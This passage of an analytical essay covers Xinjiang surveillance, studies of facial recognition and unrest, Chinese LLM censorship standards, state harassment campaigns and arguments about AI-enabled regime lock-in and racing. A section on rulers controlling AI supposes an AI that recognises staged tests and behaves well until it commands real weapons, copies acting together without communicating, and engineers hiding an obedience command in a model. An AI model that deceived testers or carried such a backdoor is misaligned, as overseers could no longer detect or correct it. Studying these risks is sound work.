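The platform then flagged departures from what the police considered normal, such as using a phone registered to another person, consuming a lot of electricity, or leaving one's registered area without permission. Officials also had to treat people as suspicious if they avoided their neighbours, avoided using their own front door, or used any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. If someone had got a new phone number, officials had to investigate that person's relatives.

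Many of these rules were simple. For example, officials had to investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system used more advanced methods, but thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. China's harshest use of surveillance data may therefore have needed little of what people now call AI.

According to the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to camps and criminally detained another 706. The researcher Adrian Zenz used the Xinjiang Police Files, a larger leak from 2022, to calculate that more than 12% of adults in Konasheher county were in camps or prisons in 2017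 and 2018.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms make a perfect police state impossible, but such errors did little to protect people in Xinjiang. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), notes that early versions of the platform wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question. An official slogan said that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". A government willing to lock up large numbers of harmless people can use a very inaccurate system.

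The platform still needed a great deal of labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the platform's demands. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so superiors could use the same software to monitor both residents and officials. This is a small example of how technology can help a ruler control his agents.

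Much less is known about the platform today. Associated Press journalists who visited Xinjiang in 2021 found fewer checkpoints and a less visible police presence, but residents were still afraid. The government says it has closed the camps, though many former detainees are serving long prison sentences. The 2017 app is good evidence of how the authorities ran the campaign at its height, but not of how much they have automated since.

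### Whether facial recognition reduces unrest

Xinjiang provides little evidence about what AI adds to repression, because the government brought in new technology, mass detention and thousands of extra police at the same time. The best attempt to isolate the effect of AI is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which covers all of China. It examines whether police buy facial recognition because of unrest, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and whether the purchases help the companies that make it.

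The researchers found 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. Of the 7,837 such companies they found in China, only 1,095 had won any of these contracts. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

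Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county or small province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the paper's averages, that is roughly 18 more episodes of unrest followed by 0.7 more contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were responding to it.

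Some other change, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest, because a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but has no obvious connection with police budgets. They combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical method to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest predicted in this way also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

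They used the weather again to find out whether the technology worked. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours protest should matter less where the police already have a lot of it. With *A* as the number of standard deviations by which a prefecture's stock of police AI exceeds the average, their basic estimate is:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

In a prefecture one standard deviation above the average, favourable weather therefore has about a quarter less effect. With all the economic controls included, the reduction is 28%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 54%. The evidence for a reduction is fairly convincing, but its size is very uncertain.

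Several checks support the result. AI bought by public bodies other than the security agencies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. Surveillance cameras alone also had no clear effect, but cameras combined with facial recognition reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by half or more. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks.

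The purchases also seem to have helped the companies. In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products (49%) than otherwise expected. About five of them were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. This suggests a cycle in which government spending on repression funds better AI, which then makes repression easier.

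The evidence for that cycle is weaker when the comparison is stricter. Companies with security contracts released about ten more products than companies with other government contracts from places with similar levels of unrest. When Beraja and colleagues controlled for company and contract size, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. Product counts also don't measure quality.

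The study has other limits. Only a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands or threats. Chinese media are censored, although the authors found similar results for all three types of episode, which are probably censored to different degrees. The police also chose where to buy AI, so those places may have differed in ways that the checks missed. A contract shows that a police department paid for a system, not that officers used it well. The authors say their results don't show that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

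Later events are consistent with surveillance having a modest effect on protest. In November 2022 people in several heavily monitored cities protested against China's Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The cameras didn't prevent the protests, but police traced many participants afterwards, partly through their phones. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor counted 937 protests and similar events in the third quarter of 2024, 27% more than a year earlier. Most protests in China are about wages, housing or land, and the authorities tolerate some of them, so surveillance may do more to stop people from organising against the party than to stop them from protesting at all.

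### Language models in police stations and courts

Police forces began to adopt language models in large numbers in early 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Ryan and colleagues found that many local police bureaus had announced they would use it to assess risks, dispatch officers and analyse data. One county in Gansu said its system could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles. Few of the announcements describe results, and the ASPI researchers think such uses are at a fairly early stage.

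Some of the older claims are less impressive than they sound. In 2019 a Shanghai newspaper reported that the city's "Public Security Brain" had more than 700,000 "neurons", meaning detectors and sensors, but these seem to include ordinary equipment such as smoke detectors. Police in the city of Jiujiang say that their 560 drones provide a comprehensive "safety net" over 4,200 square kilometres. One drone for every 7.5 square kilometres is far fewer than Amodei's scenario of a drone following every citizen would require.

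AI has gone further in the courts. In 2019 Shanghai launched its "206 System", built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, to combine data from police, prosecutors and judges. It helps officials decide whether to arrest or release a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not give them full details of its data, methods or accuracy.

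Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models, including DeepSeek. If the model recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and fill in an approval form for a superior. The prosecutor can still disagree, but agreeing is less work. This is the clearest documented case of AI reducing the discretion of the people who carry out the state's orders.

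The effect on defendants is harder to judge. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so AI could hardly make convictions much more likely, but it can make them faster. Anhui province says its system cut the time prosecutors need to review certain common cases by 50–70%. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the threats from AI in the justice system differ from existing ones in degree, not in kind. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for their study, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese officials who presented these systems as achievements.

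Prisons have some of the most intrusive systems. One in Guangzhou used facial recognition at roll call to flag prisoners who looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. Fujian's prison authority said in 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family background and risk assessments. Nobody has shown that such systems can read emotions or predict behaviour reliably, and a prisoner has almost no way to challenge a wrong result.

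### Censorship by language model

Chinese regulators require companies to build censorship into language models before releasing them. A national standard issued in 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, from terrorism to "violating core socialist values". Companies must test each model with questions from a bank of at least 2,000. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden subjects and fewer than 5% of those it should answer. A published set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

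The standard allows some mistakes in both directions. A model can pass even if it answers one forbidden question in twenty, which would add up to many answers across hundreds of millions of users. Companies therefore add filters outside the model. Baidu's Ernie Bot, for example, ended a conversation at once when a user asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a reference to the Winnie-the-Pooh pictures that people use to mock Xi.

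ASPI tested whether models also censor pictures by showing 200 images to models from four Chinese developers and two American ones and asking, in English and Chinese, what the images meant. Most of the images showed sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. The Chinese models censored more than the American ones. Some refused to answer, while others described a picture but left out what made it sensitive. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the strongest signs of censorship, and its answers about Tiananmen varied more when the question was in Chinese.

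Some Chinese models refused even when they ran on American servers, so at least part of the censorship is in the models themselves and remains when people abroad download them. But censorship can be hard to distinguish from ignorance. DeepSeek's small image model gave incomplete answers, perhaps because it didn't recognise the events. OpenAI's ChatGPT also toned down some of its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

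Language models also help to censor what people write. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that would flag sensitive material, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The dataset was on an unsecured server, and it is unclear who made it. A language model can recognise a complaint even when it contains none of the banned words that traditional filters look for.

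Companies also sell censorship to each other. Platforms are legally responsible for what their users post, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built moderation systems, which they offer to smaller firms. Tencent's system can check nicknames and group chats on workplace platforms. Baidu's sorts posts by risk and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Private companies therefore pay part of the cost of improving the government's censorship, and they compete to make it cheaper.

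People still do some of the censoring. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that employers wanted "political acumen" and a good sense of the news. Machines struggled with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party allowed. They also did badly in Uyghur and Tibetan. Commercial demand for models in those languages is too low, so the state is paying for models that can monitor them. The advertisements date from 2025, and models have become much better since then. They probably handle satire better now, but people still have to supply each new taboo before a model can enforce it.

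China's leaders want to go further. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* describes a study session on 28 November 2025 at which the Politburo supported using AI to govern the internet.

### Harassing critics

Companies that make language models can sometimes see how officials use them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such operations in the user's province alone, and other provinces had similar teams. The operations had used thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics.

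Some tactics were old-fashioned. Officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photos of the posters online. Others posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not confirm most of these claims, but it found traces of several operations, including a fake obituary and gravestone pictures for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive.

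The user also asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it, with very little success. The campaign's YouTube videos had no more than four views each when investigators checked, and according to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. Harassment had more effect than propaganda. According to the reports, some dissidents posted less or gave up altogether.

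The user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers. If so, American companies cannot see or block much of this work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. Anthropic's reports have the same limit, because a company can only detect what people do with its own models.

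OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported on two more groups of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says that their users invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who criticised the United States, and asked ChatGPT for code to log in to many social media accounts automatically. At least one suspected fake account posted an edited picture of a data centre. OpenAI is building data centres, so it has an interest in suggesting that opposition to them is foreign propaganda. The operations could still be real, but that wouldn't show that they influenced the debate.

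Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe more ambitious plans, including AI-generated personas that adapt to the people they talk to. Researchers at Vanderbilt University published some of the documents in 2025. GoLaxy had also gathered information on 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied the account, and the documents may be partly sales material.

### Sales to other countries

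China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper by Beraja, Yang and their co-authors, counted 201 deals in which Chinese companies sold facial recognition abroad, compared with 128 for American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China, particularly in years when they had unrest. The paper found no such pattern for American sales.

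Democracies buy surveillance technology as well. Steven Feldstein's 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, including about half of the advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more technology, which probably explains much of the difference. An index of purchases can't measure how buyers use the technology, which depends on their courts, police and press.

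It is also hard to tell whether Chinese technology makes governments more repressive, because a ruler already planning a crackdown has good reason to buy cameras first. The 2023 paper found that political institutions tended to weaken after autocracies and weak democracies imported the technology during unrest, but the unrest might have caused both the imports and the weakening. Foreign buyers often lack the trained police and detailed population records that make such systems useful in China.

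### Why the system is far from seamless

China's surveillance consists of many systems that different agencies bought at different times. Human Rights Watch noticed that the Xinjiang app let officials record that a missing person had left the region. Officials would presumably not have needed to enter this if the platform had been connected to police systems in the rest of China. Better software can make databases easier to combine, but officials also have political reasons to withhold data, because it gives them influence and could reveal their mistakes.

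Collecting so much data also creates risks. In 2022 an anonymous seller asked ten bitcoin for what appeared to be police records on about a billion people, taken from a database in Shanghai. Journalists confirmed some entries by calling the people listed. Records like these could help criminals and foreign spies, and perhaps the regime's opponents.

China has no national social credit score that determines what each citizen can do, though many foreigners believe an algorithm assigns one. The term "social credit" covers rules for companies, a court blacklist of people who refuse to pay their debts, and local schemes that award points for things like volunteering. The penalties can be serious, and by mid-2019 the authorities had blocked more than 26 million attempts to buy plane tickets. But officials draw up the lists mostly from court judgments and regulatory records, with little need for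 AI.

Money is another limit. Local governments pay for much of the equipment, and their income from selling land fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2024. Language models are cheap to run, but surveillance also requires maintaining cameras and paying officers. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China still relies mainly on people. He estimates that about 1% of the population inform for the police, which would be around 14 million people.

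Public opinion restrains the government less than one might expect. In an online survey of about 2,200 people in 2018, the political scientist Genia Kostka found that 80% approved of social credit. Many saw it as a way to punish dishonest businesses. Some respondents may have been afraid to criticise the government, but others seem not to have known that social credit could be used for repression. When Kostka and two colleagues told people this in a later experiment, support fell.

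Chinese law protects people from companies much better than from the state. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits what businesses can collect, and rules from 2025 require them to offer an alternative to facial recognition for checking identity. But government bodies can process data to carry out their legal duties, and they don't have to tell people if doing so would interfere with those duties. Human Rights Watch points out that the police answer only to the party. These laws are very unlikely to stop the security services, even though they could stop a shop from scanning its customers' faces.

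### How much this says about superintelligence

None of this evidence involves AI close to superintelligence. The facial-recognition study ends in 2020, before modern language models, and its estimates can't simply be extended to much more capable AI. Its formula is only a linear approximation. It implies that favourable weather would stop causing unrest once police AI reached four standard deviations above the average, a level few prefectures came anywhere near. Much more capable AI might also work in entirely different ways, for instance by identifying organisers before they meet.

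Some of today's limits on surveillance and censorship look temporary. AI agents could read the reports that exhausted officials in Xinjiang used to work through, combine databases with incompatible formats, and do most of the work of human censors. Ryan and colleagues expect the remaining need for human reviewers to shrink. If reading and judging become almost free, local budgets will limit phone and internet monitoring less, but they will limit the number of cameras and guards as much as before.

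Other limits depend more on politics than on how intelligent the AI is. Ministries may still refuse to share data, and companies will still exaggerate what their products can do. Leaders would also have to decide how much harm to innocent people to accept. In Xinjiang, they accepted a great deal of it while using software that often did little more than apply a list of rules.

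## Whether AI-enabled totalitarian rule could last and spread

China has come out of totalitarian rule once. Mao's government decided where people lived, what they grew and what they could safely say, but within a few years of his death in 1976 most Chinese people were living fairly normal lives again. If AI let the Communist Party restore that kind of control, the harm would depend largely on how long it lasted and how many countries it reached. Some researchers think superintelligence could keep a regime in power for centuries or much longer, because it might remove most of what brought earlier regimes to an end.

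### Why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examined those causes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or could have lasted if their leaders had chosen differently. He started from a list in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* of four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, the masses revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong, or the rulers lose the will to govern.

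Nazi Germany fell to conquest. Hitler's generals wanted a more cautious foreign policy, and Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had followed one. Some officers nearly killed him with a bomb in 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war.

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors softened the system. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the forced labourers and admitted some of Stalin's crimes, which demoralised believers in the party. His colleagues removed him and ended public discussion of those crimes, but the generation that had served under Stalin was growing old. In 1985 the Politburo chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle, effectively privatised farming, and made ideology much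 less important in daily life. The Party stayed in power, but its rule became authoritarian rather than totalitarian.

Caplan gives popular revolt a small part in the end of totalitarian rule. He points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In his view, totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. They could also see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Some ordinary citizens learned this too, but senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves, and many lost faith in the system they ran.

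This creates a dilemma for a totalitarian regime. It can cut itself off so that its future leaders never see an alternative, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it. Or it can stay open and risk the rise of a reformer like Gorbachev. Caplan thinks ordinary authoritarian governments hardly have this problem, because many of them make their people reasonably prosperous. China today fits that description fairly well, so a return to totalitarian rule would bring back a problem the Party has largely escaped.

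There are very few cases to learn from, and Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one. North Korea's history suggests that a regime can survive succession and isolate its people without advanced AI. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice in 78 years, keeps most people from seeing the outside world, and now has nuclear weapons to deter its much richer neighbours.

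### How AI might remove these causes

In "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years. People die, and they can't fully control what their successors want. An AI system's goals exist as digital data, which computers can copy exactly. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises the procedure in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A government would:

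1. train an AGI that understands a constitution and has the goal of enforcing it
2. give the AGI the power to do so, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution
3. store copies in many places, so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all
4. reload the original from time to time, to check whether the versions doing the work still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The regime's constitution could contain anything, including permanent CCP rule. Extra copies protect it against fires and missiles, but every copy would share any flaw in the original.

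AI could help a totalitarian regime deal with succession. It could refuse to obey a new leader who tried to liberalise. AI-driven research could also let the ruler live much longer by slowing or stopping ageing. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they had stayed in peak condition.

An AI could also take the ruler's place. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might purge each other if each wanted supreme power for itself, as Stalin did. A ruler would do better with AI that shared his plans for the country but not his personal ambition.

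Loss of belief among the elite is harder to prevent. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat came from hidden sceptics inside the party. Caplan worries more about brain scans and genetic screening, which could keep such sceptics out of power.

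AI that read everything officials wrote might find some of the sceptics too. False alarms, which make it so hard to pick out dissidents among 1.4 billion people, matter much less here. Suppose 100 of 10,000 senior officials were secret reformers and a test was right 99% of the time. It would flag 99 reformers and 99 loyal officials, and the Party could simply avoid promoting any of them. But no test can detect opinions that someone hasn't formed yet. Khrushchev served Stalin for decades, and Caplan accepts that his change of course may have been unforeseeable. Screening of this kind would also reward loyalty over competence, which leads to worse decisions in the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*

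The regime could instead rely on fewer people and let AI do most of the work of officials and soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that it would be much easier to guarantee the permanent loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones. The historian Stephen Kotkin said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that autocracies need engineers to build modern weapons and industry, but don't want them to have their own ideas about politics. AI that can do the engineering could end that dependence.

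They would also ease Caplan's dilemma, because a closed country with superintelligence could make its own discoveries, though it would still be in danger if foreign AI were much better. MacAskill adds that AI could help leaders foresee disasters and avoid blunders. He also argues that if science eventually ran out of major discoveries, new technology would stop upsetting the balance of power.

Holden Karnofsky, a proponent of the lock-in theory who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls his own main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*.

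### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. Its half-life, the time within which it has an even chance of ending, is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*) years.

| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | 2 in a billion |
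| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% |

The 2% figure is only an illustration, but it is compatible with the CCP's record. The Party has ruled for 77 years, and a regime with a 2% yearly risk of losing power would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting that long.

The whole argument about lock-in depends on whether AI would move a regime from the top of this table to the bottom or beyond. Nobody has measured this, because AI that could run a state doesn't exist yet, and governments haven't used weaker AI for long enough to show whether it helps them last longer.

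Data on past dictators give a rough idea of how much solving the problem of succession would help a regime survive. *When Dictators Die* finds that a leader's death in office rarely leads to regime change. A Good Authority article by the same two researchers says the study covered all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for leaders who left in other ways. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that even in personalist dictatorships, where one leader dominates, the regime survives the leader's death about 80% of the time.

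A 20% risk every 16 years is about 1.4% a year. Removing that risk from a total of 2% a year would leave 0.6% and raise the half-life from 34 to about 115 years, a large change but still far from lock-in. To reach 0.1%, AI would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse without adding new ones. If it removed all the old dangers but had a 1% chance each year of breaking down or turning on the regime, the half-life would be only 69 years.

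These figures measure how long regimes last, not how long totalitarian control lasts. The Soviet and Chinese parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died but became less repressive, so a succession probably threatens totalitarian control more than the regime. The fall of a regime also doesn't necessarily bring freedom. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, covers 280 autocratic regimes and reports that about half of regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

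A regime's yearly risk of losing power may also not be constant. MacAskill thinks a regime could reach "lock-in escape velocity" by using each period in power to secure a longer one. In his example, a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have a 48% chance of completing seven steps, which would cover 1,270 years. If it instead faced a 10% risk every ten years, its chance of lasting that long would be less than two in a million. So a regime might last for a very long time without knowing at the start how to do it. But each step would have to cover twice as many years as the one before at no greater risk, and it is disputed whether AI would make that possible.

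### One country, several blocs or the whole world

Lasting control would require the least if it were limited to China. Beijing would need AI good enough to replace most of its human enforcers and enough military strength to prevent foreign powers from overthrowing it, which its nuclear weapons may already provide. It would not need to reach superintelligence first. But its officials could still compare China with freer countries, and the regime would have to avoid falling too far behind those countries for as long as it ruled. MacAskill thinks lock-in within one country could last indefinitely if that country came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of global power.

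This kind of rule could spread without conquest. Amodei thinks it may be the default outcome in autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology. A foreign president whose police and soldiers were Chinese-made AI might be safe from his own people, but he would depend on Beijing, which could have built in a way to switch them off. Some dictators would probably keep their own soldiers for that reason, even if those soldiers were unreliable.

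A world of several autocratic blocs, like the three superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be harder to bring about. Caplan thinks totalitarian rule would be more stable in such a world than it was in the twentieth century, because no free country would make the blocs look bad by comparison, and each would only have to keep up with other stagnant societies. Amodei fears a version in which each bloc uses AI both to hold off the others and to repress its own people.

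For this to last, defence would have to stay easier than attack, or one bloc would eventually conquer the rest. The large democracies would also have to become autocracies, through conquest or a seizure of power at home, and a Chinese lead in AI wouldn't necessarily cause either. Finally, the blocs would have to hold together, because Caplan writes that the more independent countries there are, the greater the chance that one liberalises.

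A single world regime would be the hardest to create but would probably last the longest, since it would have no foreign enemies and its people would have no freer countries to envy. It could even let science stagnate. To create one by force, Beijing would need a decisive strategic advantage, and then the means to disarm every other government and police more than eight billion people. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. Caplan thinks it very unlikely that whoever made a breakthrough in AI could keep it to themselves long enough to subdue the world. He worries more that countries will gradually and peacefully form a democratic world government, perhaps to deal with some global danger, and that it will later turn totalitarian.

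Caplan gave a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and raised it to 25% if only one country was left. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. Political unification changes his estimate more than cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, which lowers it to 3% if parents are free to use it as they like and raises it to 10% if governments regulate it heavily. He admits that his estimates involve a lot of guesswork, and he was writing long before modern language models.

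Even a world regime might not be permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that it would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

### Whether the ruler would control his own AI

All of this assumes that a ruler can make AI do what he wants. MacAskill's first step is to train an AGI with exactly the right goal, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for AI much smarter than its makers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term because they depend on coercion, and threats cannot frighten a machine into confessing or obeying.

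A ruler might not need to threaten an AI system whose goals he has chosen. He can also test it in thousands of staged situations and erase it if it fails, which he can't easily do with generals. But an AI that intended to disobey might recognise the tests and behave well until it controlled real weapons. Copies of the same AI might also all act at once without communicating, whereas human plotters have to recruit each other, which exposes many plots. A ruler who replaced a million soldiers with copies of one model would face far fewer small acts of disobedience, but he might lose the whole army in a day.

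The ruler would also have to worry about the people who run the AI. Someone has to write its instructions, update it and hold the passwords, and an engineer could hide a command that made it obey the engineer in a crisis. The ruler could require several people to approve every change, but then he would depend on their cooperation, which he was using AI to avoid. He could have a second AI look for hidden commands, but he would have to trust the people who built it.

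The difficulty of controlling AI is a good reason for a dictator to be careful, but it gives the people he rules much less reason for hope. If he lost control of the AI, power would pass to it or to whoever had captured it. The cameras, files and drones would still be in place, and his subjects might be no better off.

### Factions, plenty and the Party's own fears

Before the Party could lock anything in, its leaders would have to agree on what to lock in and who would be in charge. Joseph Torigian, the guest on Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), has studied the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. He disputes the usual view that reformers won them through debate within the party, and puts more weight on personal prestige, old grudges, manipulation and force. Control of an AI that commanded the police and the army would be the biggest prize in any such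 struggle, and each faction would have reason to seize it before another faction did.

An AI loyal to Xi alone could also make the regime less durable if it let him govern without the Party. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* builds on the work of Barbara Geddes, who found that autocracies run by a party are more resilient than military or personalist ones. China would then be closer to a personalist regime, and more likely to fall unless AI also removed the reasons such regimes fall.

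But AI might help the factions make peace. According to Good Authority, most autocrats avoid naming a successor because the heir could build up support and push them out early. An AI in control of the army could enforce a rule that the heir takes over only when the leader dies or retires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests advanced AI could let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely. Rival leaders might therefore agree to share power through a system that none of them could redirect. They would all have to trust the system, and they would have to agree before any of them was strong enough to do without an agreement.

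China may have to deal with succession before such AI exists, since Xi is 73. Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55.

Great wealth might soften Party rule without ending it. If superintelligence made China vastly richer, its leaders could afford to satisfy almost everyone, and a government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to punish people for complaining. But leaders relaxed control after Stalin and Mao partly because it cost too much, and AI would make control cheaper. *Algorithmic A-Legality* predicts that AI will leave authoritarian states with more redundant and disaffected citizens, but people whose work nobody needs can't pressure a government by going on strike.

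MacAskill thinks a dictatorship with such advanced technology might not need to be totalitarian. Most of its population would probably be AI, and it could design both AI and human citizens to support it sincerely. It would not need to watch people it knew would never rebel. Life there might be pleasant, but the government would be as hard to change as one that ruled by terror.

The Party's fear of uncontrolled AI could also hold it back. The November warning in *Qiushi* suggests that some in the Party take the danger seriously, and the Party has always insisted on commanding the army, so it seems unlikely to hand that command to a machine it doesn't understand. Military rivalry could weaken this caution if Chinese leaders thought slower, human-led forces would lose a war. If the Party stayed cautious, it could still use weaker AI to read messages and pick out suspects, while people kept command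 of the weapons and chose the next leader. Repression would then be cheaper and more thorough, but the next leader could still relax it, as Khrushchev and Gorbachev did.

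## Whether an American lead or a shared slowdown would be safer

People who warn about a Chinese lead usually conclude that the United States should stay ahead. An American lead also has dangers, because American companies could lose control of their AI or the people in charge of it could abuse their power. The two countries could instead slow down together, but each would have to trust the other to do so or find a way to check.

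### How racing makes developers less careful

Developers in a race can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and each knows that its rivals can do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

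A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

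*s* = *µ* / (*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

With two teams and *e* = *µ* = 1, both choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With *µ* still at 1, the risk changes with the number of teams, how hostile they are and what they know.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
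| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases. The race is safest when nobody knows any team's skill. But if enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's skill than for each team to know only its own. When everyone knows every team's skill, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. If it leads by Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 leaves a 20% risk.

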